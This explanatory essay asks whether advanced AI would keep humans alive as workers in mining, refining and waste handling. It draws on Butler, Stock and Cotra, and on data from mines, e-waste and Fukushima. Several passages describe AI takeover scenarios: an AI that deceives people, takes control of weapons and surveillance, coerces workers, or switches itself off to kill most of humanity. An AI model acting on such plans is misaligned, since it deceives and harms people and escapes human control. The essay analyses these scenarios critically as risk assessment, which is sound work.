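# Whether advanced AI would keep humans alive as a labour force for resource extraction and waste handling

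## What is the argument that AI would keep people alive for their labour?

Artificial intelligence (AI) runs on physical equipment. A chatbot's answer comes from chips in a data centre, which draws power from a grid, and the materials for all of these come out of the ground. People dig up many of those materials, work in the refineries and chip factories, drive the trucks, repair the power lines and cart off the waste. This equipment and work make up the AI supply chain, which must keep running for AI to exist and grow.

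Some writers infer from these facts that a very powerful AI would keep people alive, at least until robots could take over the work. The inference appears in popular books and in online arguments over whether AI could destroy humanity, and a version of it stood in a newspaper letter as early as 1863. If it is sound, people have some protection that does not depend on engineers working out how to give AI good goals. In steps, it runs as follows:

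1. AI depends on a physical supply chain.
2. Parts of that supply chain need people.
3. An agent with long-term goals preserves what it needs to reach them.
4. So an AI with long-term goals would preserve people.

This argument depends only on the AI planning ahead, not on it sparing people out of kindness.

Premises 1 and 2 are hard to dispute as descriptions of today. Premise 3 is ordinary means-end reasoning, because an AI with any fifty-year goal will need working chips and electricity in the meantime. The problem is the step from these premises to the conclusion. A haulage firm maintains its trucks only while it has loads for them, sells the ones it doesn't need, and cares about their condition only as far as the loads require. Under premise 3, people would matter to an AI in the same way, so the argument could fail at three points.

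Premise 2 is only about the present, and the need for human labour may end. Once machines can do the digging, hauling and repairing, premise 3 gives no further reason to keep anyone alive.

The argument may also cover only some people. If, for illustration, the supply chain required fifty million workers, an AI would have a reason to keep them alive, along with the farmers, doctors and parents who sustain the workforce. Its need for labour would give it no reason to keep the remaining billions alive.

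AI's need for human labour may keep people alive without keeping them free, because a mine that needs workers can still produce ore if they aren't allowed to leave.

How much these gaps matter depends on who the agent in premise 3 is. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a survey of what very fast AI progress might bring, lists AI takeover and the concentration of power as separate challenges, and the labour argument has the same two cases. In the first, a misaligned AI is in control, with goals that conflict with what people want, and it doesn't value human welfare for its own sake. In the second, the AI obeys its owners, but they are few and they own the economy it runs.

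The second case has a different threshold because the owners are themselves people. A misaligned AI could do without human labour once its machines could keep running with nobody left. Before a small group of owners could do without everyone else's labour, they and their machines would have to provide the owners with food, medical care and support in old age, as well as producing chips and power. Owners may also care about other people, or fear them. The labour argument leaves out both motives and concerns only how far people's usefulness would protect them.

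### Samuel Butler's horses and dogs

In June 1863 the future English novelist Samuel Butler published a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* in a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, under the pseudonym "Cellarius". Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life. He suggested that they descended from one another as animals do, but were selected for their usefulness to people. He thought that over the ages they would become the superior race, and that people would then be to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

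Butler inferred from this that people would live rather well. He reasoned that people depend on their animals and, on the whole, treat them kindly, and that machines would depend on people just as heavily and could be expected to behave in the same way. People would attend at the birth of new machines, feed them, treat them when they were sick, and deal with their dead by burying them or "working up their corpses into new machines". The argument therefore included waste handling and recycling among the human jobs from the beginning.

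Butler also compared the machines' dependence on humans with humans' dependence on other animals. If every animal in Great Britain except man died, and all contact with foreign countries ceased at the same moment, the loss of human life would be terrible. He argued that the machines would be as badly off, or worse, if mankind disappeared.

Butler is inconsistent about how long machines would depend on people. He first says that humans will "always" be responsible for the birth of machines, but then says this will hold only until machines develop reproductive organs of their own. He thought that day was very remote, but that it may well come eventually, since people have an interest in helping machines reach it. People's own efforts would therefore hasten the end of the dependence that protects them. Butler did not mean to reassure anyone. He ends the letter by demanding immediate war to the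 death against every machine, and adds that if this is impossible, human servitude has already begun.

All three weak points appear in the comparison with horses. An owner feeds a horse and calls the vet, but also breaks it to harness, decides whether it may breed, keeps only as many horses as there is work for, and shoots a horse that goes lame.

Butler returned to the idea in his 1872 satirical novel *Erewhon*. In a preface to a later edition, he recalled writing the 1863 piece before any other part of the book. The novel's narrator visits a country that has destroyed its machinery, and he translates the treatise that persuaded its people to do so. The argument from dependence reappears almost word for word in *The Machines*, the chapters that contain this treatise, but Butler now attributes it to complacent people whom the treatise's author despises.

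These people admit that the machines will rule "with a rod of iron", though they will not eat us. They argue that slaves are tolerably happy under good masters, that the change will be too gradual to shock anyone, and that most people will accept any arrangement that brings better food and clothing at a lower price. They conclude that human happiness is safe so long as man "continues to be in any way profitable to the machines". Their reassurance depends entirely on that condition, and nobody in the chapter explains why it should continue to hold. The treatise does not challenge it either. It rejects any common ground with people who can argue in this way and calls for the destruction of three hundred years of mechanical improvements. It objects to the bargain but does not dispute the prediction that machines would keep useful people.

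Elsewhere in the treatise, the author gives a colder account of why anyone works. An engine driver obeys his masters because they supply food and warmth. If they withhold these, he stops driving, just as the engine stops when it runs short of fuel. On this view, the worker's wants are met only as far as the work requires, which fits poorly with the picture of humans as kindly treated pets.

In Butler's story, the one serious reply to the treatise anticipates the case of the few owners. A rival writer argues that machines are extra limbs rather than a separate race, and that a train is a giant foot that five hundred people may own together. But these limbs cost money, so only millionaires have the full set, while the poor remain hampered and slow. In his account, machines never rule anyone and only add to the powers of the people who can pay for them. He does not ask whether the millionaires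 would still have a use for the poor.

### Gregory Stock's willing servants

Gregory Stock, a biophysicist who writes about technology, makes a more cheerful recent version of the argument in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'* (Stock, 2026), an extract from a book about the generation now growing up with AI. He argues that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far beyond human ability, would find people too useful to discard. He does not expect AI to end in catastrophe.

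Stock thinks that people and an AI would have very little to fight over. Computing equipment does best in cold and vacuum and suffers from water, so an AI would prefer space. Earth would offer it almost nothing except people and the materials they extract. Stock then imagines how a fairly mediocre AI might plan. It would get people to build power stations, memory and advanced chips, and to mine great quantities of rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics, because that work is "too messy for robots". It would persuade them that the whole scheme was their own idea. As a precaution, it would have them put monitoring devices everywhere and hand over control of their weapons. Stock says people are already doing all this, eagerly and at low cost, and asks why a superintelligence would want to be rid of them.

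This is reasonable evidence for premise 2, since enormous numbers of people do work to extend AI, and at present the work would stop without them. It is poor evidence about what an AI would choose, because people build server farms for wages, from companies that expect a profit, and no AI arranged this. The remark about rare earths is an aside in an imagined monologue and isn't based on any particular mine or robot. Stock's servants are also willing only because the AI has deceived them, and they live under constant surveillance, so people who survived this way would have little freedom.

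Stock then gives the best objection to his own view. Suppose, he writes, that the AI is heartless, feels no gratitude towards its makers, has no curiosity about them and grudges them even the little they consume. It could wait a hundred years while people went on serving it, and would not need a war. In that time people would mass-produce robots to run the factories, train them to do everything humans now do, and come to rely on AI for power, water, transport and friendship. One day the AI would switch itself off, and Stock supposes that 95 per cent of the population would die within months. The AI would then start up again, hunt down the survivors and take over a world of nearly undamaged machines.

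Stock offers the story as a test of plausibility and says he does not understand why an AI would want such a thing. Even so, the story shows that his reassurance depends on people not yet having been replaced. The servants who are useful at first are later discarded, after they have built and trained their own replacements, much as Butler expected people to help machines reproduce. Butler also anticipated the danger of the switch-off. According to the treatise in his novel, a sudden loss of steam power would be like doubling the population with no extra food. People and AI therefore depend on each other, but in Stock's story people's dependence grows while the AI's shrinks. He mentions one use for people that might remain after the robots arrive, as insurance against an unforeseen crisis. An AI might well want such insurance, but it would hardly need eight billion people for it.

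### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, made Butler's question about when machines could reproduce without help more exact and added the condition of indefinite growth. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and first published the post in Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter she edits. She proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone to replace the vague term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which usually means AI that can do essentially any job a person can do remotely. A set of AI systems, together with the chips, robots and industry behind them, is self-sufficient if they could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely even "if every human being suddenly dropped dead".

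That condition sets a high standard. Just to avoid powering down, the AI systems would have to operate robots that maintain and eventually replace the power plants, buildings and chips. At first, they might be able to run more copies on the same hardware by making their software more efficient. Once those gains ran out, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, put up buildings to hold the chips and find power for them. To keep growing after that, they would need substitutes for whatever ran short and defences against dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

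Cotra counts an AI as not yet self-sufficient if it could run power plants through robots but people still run them. If everyone suddenly died, there might be no robots in place to take over, though she allows that the AI might find some ingenious way out. Premise 2 can therefore stay true for a while after AI has mastered every skill involved, because nobody has built enough machines.

Cotra argues that an AI that killed everyone before reaching the milestone would also bring about its own end. This is about the strongest form of the labour argument, and she doesn't overstate it. An AI could become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing some people into building what it lacked, perhaps in secret. It could also take over the world and hold it securely while still relying on people for key physical tasks. Dependence therefore gives an AI a reason not to kill everyone yet, but much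 less reason to avoid taking control or letting most people die.

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), a magazine conversation between Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, discusses weaker milestones that come before full self-sufficiency, such as how many people a given population of AIs requires and whether those people must be experts. Cotra worries that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough to sustain an AI that had turned on everyone else. She thinks AI will more likely than not become fully self-sufficient within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is fifty years. There may be no clear moment when this happens, because Cotra expects a murky period in which a few people still do odd jobs around the supply chain and nobody can tell how replaceable they are.

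### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

A later post in Planned Obsolescence divides the approach to that point into stages, sector by sector. Each stage is based on a thought experiment about what would happen to a sector's output if all the people were removed, and then if the people were returned and the machines removed.

Without people, farming today would produce nothing, because tractors and combine harvesters would sit idle. The loss would be 100 per cent, as it would have been in the year 1000. Cotra guesses that without machines, yields would fall by well over 90 per cent. The two losses add up to far more than 100 per cent because people and machines make each other more productive. Machines can therefore do nearly all the work in a sector, by any ordinary measure, while the sector still cannot run without people.

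Adequacy is the point at which machines alone can produce something, however little. In a sector that normally produces 100 units, output without people would rise from zero to perhaps one or two. Parity comes when losing the machines would hurt output more than losing the people would. People may still be better at many subtasks, and losing them could still reduce output considerably. Supremacy is the point at which output would rise if the people left. Cotra gives the example of a person teamed with a chess program, whom she calls "pure deadweight". The person can at best avoid doing harm by deferring to the program on every move. Once a sector reaches this stage, human workers are no longer worth the food and trouble they require.

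The labour argument weakens as AI becomes less dependent on human workers. Before adequacy, an AI that lost all its workers would lose everything the supply chain produces, so premise 3 applies fully. Between adequacy and supremacy, people still add to output, but the AI could carry on more slowly without them. Whether to keep them then depends on the resources they use as well as what they produce, and economists' reasoning about comparative advantage (who gives up least by doing a given job) becomes relevant. Cotra has elsewhere used a loss of 25 per cent or less as her threshold for the full automation of AI research. An AI facing a loss of that size from the supply chain might or might not keep its workers, depending on the resources they need and the trouble they could cause. After supremacy, their labour gives the AI no reason to keep them.

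One sector can be far along this path while another has hardly started. Cotra expects AI research and AI production to set the pace for the rest. By AI production she means the chips, factories, power plants and everything else that goes into making and running AI. She expects research to go first. The resulting systems would learn physical skills quickly, and the remaining work would mostly be to deploy AI in enough places and build enough actuators, the robot arms and other machine parts that move things. If she is right about the order, there will be a time when AI no longer needs human scientists but its mines and power plants would still stop without human workers.

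## Which mining, refining and waste jobs do people still do, and why?

If AI still needs miners and power-plant workers once it can do without human scientists, how well that need protects these workers depends partly on why they still have their jobs. People do some of these jobs because nobody has a machine that can. For many others a machine exists, but it costs more than the workers. A rough test is to imagine that the workers' pay rose tenfold. They are irreplaceable for now if their employer would have to pay the higher wages or close, rather than buy machines.

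The test is rough because machines take time to build. An AI that suddenly lost its cheap workers might wait years for machines to replace them, though it would know which machines to order.

### From rock to chip

The silicon in an AI chip starts as quartz. Excavators dig it from open quarries, and an electric furnace heats it with carbon to make fairly pure silicon. Chemical plants turn this into a gas, distil it and deposit it as an extremely pure solid. The refiner then melts the solid in a crucible of unusually pure quartz and slowly draws out a single crystal. Hardly anyone touches the material in the later steps, because people would contaminate it. At the electric furnace, crews still open the tap hole and break up crusts, working close to hot metal.

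Much of the quartz for the crucibles comes from a few mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Hurricane Helene stopped mining there in September 2024, and it restarted the following month after crews repaired damaged roads and power lines. The chip industry depended on those crews that month, although they would not usually be counted among its workers.

The big open-pit mines that supply copper for electrical wiring suit driverless machines well. A driverless haul truck follows a mapped road by satellite positioning and stops when its sensors detect an obstacle. The Japanese manufacturer Komatsu had put more than 700 into service by late 2024. In May 2025 a coal mine at Yimin, in Inner Mongolia, began running 100 electric ones. The mining company Rio Tinto runs trucks, drills and ore trains in Western Australia's iron mines from an office in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. All this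 equipment does regular work on ground that the mine owner controls. People still load most of the explosives into the blast holes, move pumps and cables around the pit, and repair the trucks.

At some underground mines, operators steer the loaders from the surface, but crews still go down to open new tunnels, bolt the roof and install equipment. El Teniente, a very large copper mine in Chile, had been using remotely operated loaders for years when part of it collapsed in July 2025, killing six workers.

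After mining, the work resembles running a chemical plant. Mills grind the ore, froth lifts out the copper minerals, a smelter melts them, and a refinery purifies the metal by passing a current through copper plates hung in acid. A few people in a control room supervise most of this, while others tap furnaces, clear blockages and replace corroded pumps. Refining rare earths is similar, despite Stock's remark that they are too messy for robots. Solvents separate them in long rows of tanks, and pumps move the liquid. The messiest manual work is in places such as Kachin State in Myanmar, where miners pour chemicals into hillsides and collect the run-off in open pools. People do this by hand more because of low wages and weak law than because of any shortcoming of robots.

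A copper mine leaves well over a hundred tonnes of ground-up rock, called tailings, for each tonne of metal. Pumps send the tailings as slurry to ponds behind dams, which need few workers but a lot of inspection. In 2019 a tailings dam at Brumadinho in Brazil burst and killed 270 people, most of whom worked at the mine. Its owner, Vale, has since used remote-controlled diggers to take down other dams it feared might fail.

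### How many people

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, estimates that about 21 million people worked in mining in 2019. That includes coal, oil, gas and quarrying, most of which has little to do with chips. The World Bank's *2020 State of the Artisanal and Small-Scale Mining Sector* estimates that 44.75 million people in 80 countries mine with hand tools or light machinery, often without a licence. This figure is less precise than it looks, because it adds up national estimates of different ages and quality, and governments are bad at counting people who mine illegally. The two totals also overlap, since labour surveys include some small-scale miners.

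Large industrial mines employ far fewer people. *Global Trends in Artisanal and Small-Scale Mining* (2017), a report by the Intergovernmental Forum on Mining, Minerals, Metals and Sustainable Development, gives a figure of 7 million for 2013. On these numbers, there are about six small-scale miners for every industrial one.

The usual figure for waste work is even older. In *Sustainable Development, Decent Work and Green Jobs* (2013), the ILO estimated that 15 to 20 million people made a living as informal waste pickers, compared with about 4 million in formal waste jobs. Few countries count waste pickers in their statistics, so the real number could be well outside that range.

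Nobody has worked out how many of these people work in the AI supply chain, but their work is connected to it. The Intergovernmental Forum credited small-scale miners with about a quarter of the world's tin, which is used in circuit-board solder, and a similar share of its tantalum, which is used in small electronic components.

### Small-scale miners and hand dismantlers

Small-scale miners mostly do by hand the work that excavators do elsewhere. According to the Intergovernmental Forum, their number rose from 6 million in 1993 to 40.5 million in 2017. Some of the rise may come from better counting. Poverty and high mineral prices can also explain it, but a shortage of capable machines can't, because mining machinery kept improving over that period.

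However, some veins are too narrow for machines, and many deposits are too small or remote to repay the cost of bringing one in. If wages rose tenfold, mine owners would mechanise the better sites and abandon the rest. The supply of tin and tantalum would fall, and prices would jump until industrial mines expanded. Losing these 45 million people would disrupt the AI supply chain, perhaps badly for a few years, but it could recover without them.

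*The Global E-waste Monitor 2024*, from two United Nations bodies, estimates that the world produced 62 million tonnes of electronic waste in 2022, of which only 22.3 per cent was documented as properly collected and recycled. Much of the rest ends up with informal dismantlers, who burn the plastic off cables to get the copper, heat circuit boards over coals to loosen the chips, and use acid to recover gold.

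Human adaptability is still useful in dismantling electronics and sorting household rubbish. Apple's robot Daisy takes apart about 200 iPhones an hour, but it handles only iPhones, whereas a person with a screwdriver and a hammer can dismantle a printer, a router or a battered device without a label. AMP, an American company, says its sorting robots make about 80 picks a minute, roughly twice what a person manages, but people still stand by to pull out tangled cables and stray batteries.

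Dismantlers are useful because they can adapt, but an AI could do without them by buying more smelters or mining more ore. Large smelters can take circuit boards whole or shredded and recover the metals from the melt. Industry also already does without much of the metal in old electronics, because it goes to dumps.

By far the largest groups in the workforce figures, small-scale miners and waste pickers, do jobs that machines or other methods could mostly take over. An AI would struggle to replace repair crews, electricians, tunnel builders and others who deal with whatever has gone wrong, but there are far fewer of them. This weakens the argument that an AI would keep humans alive for their labour.

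### Fukushima Daiichi

Three reactors melted down at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant after the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011. The government and the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), badly want to keep people out of the reactors and have spent years building robots to work there instead. If people still have to do some of the clean-up, it is probably because the machines cannot do it, rather than because human labour is cheap.

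Nuclear waste is also part of the AI supply chain wherever reactors power data centres, although most of it is very different from the debris at Fukushima. In an ordinary plant, operators use machines to move spent fuel underwater, in intact bundles of a known shape. At Fukushima, about 880 tonnes of fuel melted and mixed with the wreckage of the reactors. By October 2026, TEPCO had removed about a billionth of this debris: about 0.9 grams in two attempts, as Jiji Press reported in *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor*.

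The radiation is too strong for anyone to fetch the debris in person. TEPCO's *Results of RPV internal investigation using the existing reactor water level instrument* (2026) lists dose rates of roughly 15 to 70 grays an hour for the most radioactive part of the Unit 2 reactor building. Without treatment, a whole-body dose of four or five grays kills about half of those exposed, and at the higher rate a person would absorb that much in about four minutes. The radiation is thousands of times weaker in the rooms outside the containment vessel, where people can work for short periods.

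The robot for the first attempt, in 2024, was a telescopic pole with cameras and a gripper at its tip. Operators controlled the gripper remotely, but crews had to push the pole into the reactor by hand, using a string of 1.5-metre pipes and working in turns of 15 to 30 minutes. In The Star's *Massive Fukushima plant cleanup exposes workers to high radiation and stress* (2025), team leader Yasunobu Yokokawa told the Associated Press that his full-face mask made it hard to see and breathe, three layers of gloves made his fingers clumsy, and the time limit left everyone nervous and rushed.

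The first failure involved five pipes that contractors started carrying through the Unit 2 building on 27 July 2024. The dose rate along the route reached 4 millisieverts an hour. A millisievert measures radiation dose, adjusted for harm to the body, and the workers' limit is 100 over five years. After moving four pipes, the contractors left because their doses were approaching the maximum planned for that day. According to TEPCO's *Causes and Countermeasures for Suspension of Unit 2 PCV Fuel Debris Trial* (2024), in their hurry they reported that all five were in place. Because of the radiation, their manager did not go to check.

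The next day the crew threaded a cable through the four pipes they had. The manager then found the missing pipe, mistook it for a different one and had it placed fourth, although it belonged at the front. Nobody noticed until 22 August, about an hour into the first attempt to enter the reactor. TEPCO then called off the attempt. The pipes looked alike from the outside. Workers in full protective gear could not always read the markings, and the operators in the remote control room couldn't see the numbers at all. The crews had rehearsed the delicate steps on a mock-up, but they hadn't rehearsed carrying the pipes, which the main contractor regarded as general preparation.

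People carried the pipes because the robot depended on that job and nobody had designed a machine to do it, not because people are especially good at it.

The robot then failed on 17 September, when both cameras at its tip stopped sending pictures, probably because of the radiation. According to TEPCO's *Replacing the Cameras for the Unit 2 Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval* (2024), engineers tried switching the cameras off and on again, and later tried a higher voltage, but neither worked. They then planned to have workers replace the cameras by hand through a side hatch, and used a mock-up to test whether workers could do this in cotton gloves and three layers of rubber ones. With new cameras fitted, the gripper took hold of a fragment on 30 October, according to World Nuclear News' *Fuel debris sample extracted from Fukushima Daiichi reactor*.

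The second attempt to remove fuel debris by robot, in April 2025, brought out 0.187 grams, according to *Decommissioning of Fukushima Daiichi NPS* (2025) from METI, Japan's economy ministry. Preparing the robot took weeks of human work in a radioactive building. TEPCO trained workers for a week and set aside about two more weeks for them to replace the cameras and fit a better gripper, according to its *Replacing the Cameras/End Jig in Preparation for the Second Fuel Debris Trial* (2025).

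The third machine shows how engineers reduce that work by giving machines much of what crews did by hand in 2024. It is a jointed arm about 22 metres long, weighing 4.6 tonnes, which has to slide through an opening with one or two centimetres to spare. A tested program moves it, so nobody has to stand beside it and adjust its position by hand. Two smaller remote-controlled arms inside its housing change its tools and cameras.

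The new arm has also had plenty of trouble. Water got into a connector and interrupted communications, which TEPCO (2026) fixed with caulking. During tests at the plant in July 2026, the brake on one joint would not release, and engineers decided that the motor needed replacing. The original cameras withstood less radiation than their manufacturer had promised. Their replacements met their specification but could not survive the whole job, so TEPCO plans to keep swapping them, according to its *Unit 2 PCV Internal Investigation/Status of Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval* (2026). The arm entered the reactor on 2 October, after four postponements according to the local newspaper Iwaki Minpo's *福島第一原発２号機 新装置「ロボットアーム」で内部調査を開始* (2026). TEPCO hopes to retrieve a few grams of debris. It doesn't expect to start large-scale removal until 2037 at the earliest, as Japan Today's *Robot arm unveiled for Fukushima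 debris removal* (2026) notes.

Better AI would solve only some of these problems. An AI controller might have noticed that a pipe was out of place if it had a camera in the right spot, but it could not have kept the cameras working in that radiation or freed a jammed brake. Japan's government and TEPCO plan to set up a consortium on robots that an AI controls directly, and the economy ministry intends to budget about 400 billion yen, according to a Nikkei report relayed by Kim (2026) in *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입*. The robots being considered include survey drones and arms that cut up pipes.

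Robots have done much better with the spent fuel in the plant's storage pools, where the fuel did not melt. TEPCO emptied the Unit 4 pool of 1,533 fuel assemblies by December 2014 and the Unit 3 pool of 566 by February 2021 (World Nuclear News, *Fuel transfer work begins at Fukushima Daiichi unit 2*). It began emptying the Unit 2 pool in June 2026, using remote-controlled cranes because radiation of 3 to 5 millisieverts an hour beside the pool makes it hard for people to stay long (nuclear-news, *N-Fuel Removal from Fukushima No. 2 Reactor Pool Begins*, 2026). The cranes had removed 126 of its 615 assemblies, each in less than an hour, when TEPCO paused on 19 October for inspections and to make space in the shared pool that receives the fuel (UA.News, *126 fuel assemblies removed from Fukushima reactor No. 2*). One operator told reporters that they had practised repeatedly on dummies of almost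 the same shape and weight (*Fuel Removal at Fukushima Reactor Going Smoothly*, 2026).

Both jobs take place in the same reactor building. In the pool, every assembly has a known shape and place, and engineers could cut a hole in the wall to suit their cranes. Inside the reactor, nobody knows exactly what the arm will encounter, and it has to enter through an opening designed decades ago for another purpose. An AI that built its own power plants could make them easy for robots to service, but if it took over existing plants, its robots would have to work through similarly awkward openings.

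Besides the robots, the plant had 7,855 human workers in May 2026, all but 971 of them employed by contractors, according to the Japanese health ministry's *Exposure Dose Distribution of the Workers at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station* (2026). Their work ranges from dismantling water tanks to preparing the site for the next machine. The count doesn't show how many are irreplaceable and how many are just cheaper than machines, but many of them probably do work that a machine could do at some price.

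### Hazardous work when nobody counts the harm

Radiation gives TEPCO a strong reason to use robots because the company has to limit its workers' exposure. At 4 millisieverts an hour, a worker reaches the five-year limit in 25 hours. An employer who respects that limit must train and rotate many people to do a modest amount of work, which can make even a very expensive robot a reasonable choice.

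An AI that gave human welfare no weight would have little reason to build a robot just to spare workers moderate radiation. Eight hours in the same corridor would give a worker 32 millisieverts, which slightly raises the risk of cancer later in life but would not make anyone ill that week. The AI could keep one crew carrying pipes there for many days. That crew would get more done, and might make fewer mistakes, than people who have to leave after half an hour.

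Governments have used people in this way when robots failed. In 1986, after the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine, radiation disabled the machines sent to clear debris from the roof. The authorities then sent up more than three thousand men, mostly army reservists and known as "bio-robots", to shovel it off in turns of a few minutes or less. They needed so many because they set a dose limit for each man. With no limit, fewer men could have done the same work, and more of them would have fallen ill. Indifference to workers' health can therefore make human labour more attractive to an AI while giving it reason to keep fewer people.

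Slow-acting poisons make human labour look even cheaper. Many small-scale gold miners mix mercury into crushed ore with their hands, then burn it off and breathe the vapour. This kind of mining accounts for nearly 38 per cent of the mercury that human activity puts into the air, according to the United Nations Environment Programme's *Global Mercury Assessment 2018*. The damage builds up over years, and the miners and their families bear it while the buyer of the gold pays nothing extra. Dismantlers who breathe the smoke from burning cables are in much the same position. Even without AI, employers and buyers who don't pay for the harm already choose people over safer equipment.

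Extremely hazardous jobs still favour machines, whether humans or an AI is in charge. Sandbags in two basements at Fukushima give off up to 4,400 millisieverts an hour, according to METI, and a person beside the worst of them would receive a probably fatal dose in about an hour. Inside the reactor, a worker would collapse before finishing anything useful. An AI would also have a selfish reason to keep skilled workers away from such hazards. It could replace someone who carries pipes within a day if it had other prisoners, but an engineer who knows why a joint has jammed takes decades to raise and train.

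Even under Japan's rules, the higher doses are not spread evenly between TEPCO's employees and contractors' workers. From March to May 2026, the health ministry recorded 84 monthly doses above 5 millisieverts at Fukushima, all of them to contractors' workers. Between 2011 and 2015, by contrast, TEPCO's own employees did all the emergency work that the ministry classed as high-dose. The 1,203 employees who did it received an average of about 36 millisieverts each.

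## If AI could do all the thinking, which tasks would still need a human body?

Most jobs in a mine or a power plant combine thinking with physical work. An electrician called to a dead switchboard works out what has failed and how to fix it, then opens the panel and makes the repair. If an AI could do all the thinking in every job at least as well as a person, the electrician would be useful only for the physical work. The labour argument would then depend on the residual tasks, which are the physical tasks that still need a person after machines have taken over everything they can.

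### Bad brains or bad bodies

Several companies now sell humanoid robots that can dance and fold towels but do very little useful work. In Cotra and Lee's conversation, Cotra thinks the main obstacle is the control software, as it was for self-driving cars. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate, because the hands can't feel much or move finely enough and the machines wear out too soon.

Their disagreement affects how suddenly human labour could lose its value. If Cotra is right, robots that already exist would become useful workers as soon as a good enough AI controlled them. If Lee is right, somebody would first have to invent better hands and joints, then build factories to make them.

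One way to test a robot's body separately from its software is to let a person control it remotely. If the person can do a job through the machine, the body is good enough for that job. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that people have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have also built underwater structures and performed surgery through machines. Binder concludes that hardware is not the bottleneck. The American company 1X is taking orders for a home robot, NEO, whose owners will be able to book a remote expert for unfamiliar or complicated tasks, according to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Market Business News, 2026). A remote expert would help only if NEO's software, and not just its body, limited what it could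 do.

Demonstrations by remote control probably understate what a robot's body can do, because the operator watches through cameras and feels almost nothing the robot touches. But public demonstrations of humanoids mostly show light housework, with no digging or power tools, and an afternoon is too short to show whether the robot would still work after a month.

Factories offer better evidence for Cotra's view. About five million industrial robots were operating in 2025, according to International Federation of Robotics figures in Market Business News. Their arms can be stronger and more precise than a person's. But engineers have to plan nearly every movement in advance, which can cost several times as much as the arm. Companies therefore mostly use the robots where identical parts arrive in the same position all day. An AI that noticed a crooked part and adjusted the grip could use the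 same arms for many more jobs.

Lee also doubts that AI systems would have enough knowledge. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things about particular machines that are hard to write down. Cotra expects AI to gain this knowledge, either because companies train it to automate the work for profit or through trial and error. An AI that could do all the thinking would already have this knowledge, but earlier systems would need some people for what they know as well as for physical work.

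### How much of the work needs hands

A task analysis published online in 2026 makes much the same case as Binder and estimates how much industrial work needs a body. It starts with input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminium. It replaces all the human labour in these tables with chips and robots, then works out what an economy would look like if it produced only more of itself. Heavy industry, construction and computer-making dominate this economy. Restaurants, schools and hospitals almost disappear because robots don't need them.

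To list the tasks that remain, the analysis uses O*NET, a US government database that divides each job into activities such as reading a gauge or bolting a beam. It weights each activity by the number of people who do it and sorts the activities by what a machine would need to take them over.

| What the task involves | Share of tasks | How it could go on without people |
|---|---|---|
| Work that is unnecessary or possible from a desk | More than half | An AI does the paperwork and coordination, or the task lapses |
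| Operating a machine, such as a crane or truck | 6% | Sensors supply an AI with what the driver would see |
| Looking, measuring or inspecting | 8% | Fixed instruments, drones or walking robots send readings to an AI |
| Moving around and using hands | 33% | Robot arms and other actuators do it, where they can |

Factory jobs account for half of the work in the last row, outdoor jobs such as construction for 32 per cent, and maintenance and repair for 18 per cent. Hands-on maintenance and repair is therefore about 6 per cent of all the work.

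These shares are rough. Weighting by people ignores time, so an activity that takes a few minutes a day can count as much as one that fills a shift. The tables also describe American industry, which already uses a lot of machinery. In a country where people dig ore with hand tools, the manual share would be much larger. The analysis sorts tasks by the kind of machine they would need, without checking whether such a machine would work for each task, so the figure of 33 per cent is better supported than the claim that robots could do most of that work.

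Hospitals can be left out if a misaligned AI is in control, but not if a few human owners are, because they would still need care in old age. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded a company that makes home cleaning robots, wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* in mid-2026 that nobody had reliably demonstrated a robot that could help an elderly person with even one task such as washing, using the toilet or getting out of bed. Ageing owners might therefore still need human nurses long after robots could do all the work in their mines.

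### Cables, blind spots and old equipment

Factory work is the easiest manual work to automate because the factory's designers decide where every part goes. Specialised machines already do much of what looks like skilled handwork. An automatic screwdriver can detect a crossed thread from the twisting force, and other machines wrap tape at a set tension or join wires by ultrasound. People often only put the parts in place, and simple grippers can increasingly do that too.

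On building sites, heavy machines do most of the digging and lifting, while people lay pipes, tie steel reinforcement, and guide and bolt hanging beams. This manual work involves large pieces and coarse movements, yet nobody sells a general robot for it. According to the task analysis, this is because there is no good controller, and the robot would stand idle without one. That is plausible, but nobody can check it until someone builds the robot and tests it on a muddy site for a year.

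Cables are harder for machines to handle. Machines can cut, strip and join the wires in a wiring harness, the bundle of cables that connects the electrical parts of a car or another machine. But people still lay out almost every harness by hand, because cables bend unpredictably, designs keep changing and wages are low. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* (2026) reports that humanoids in Chinese car factories are at least eight years away from doing this job. Cloth is also hard for robots to handle. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) explains that to separate two pieces of slippery fabric, a robot has to pull hard enough to grip them but gently enough not to distort them.

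The work that is hardest to automate is in places the worker can't see. A technician may have to reach behind a pipe flange to plug in a connector, or feel for a screw at the back of a cabinet. Today's grippers have almost no sense of touch. A small camera would sometimes help, if it fit into the gap with the gripper.

Repairing old equipment often combines these difficulties. Whoever installed it assumed that a person would service it, and each breakdown is a little different. An AI could take over the diagnosis, which is much of a repairer's skill, but it would still need something that could reach the fault and fix it.

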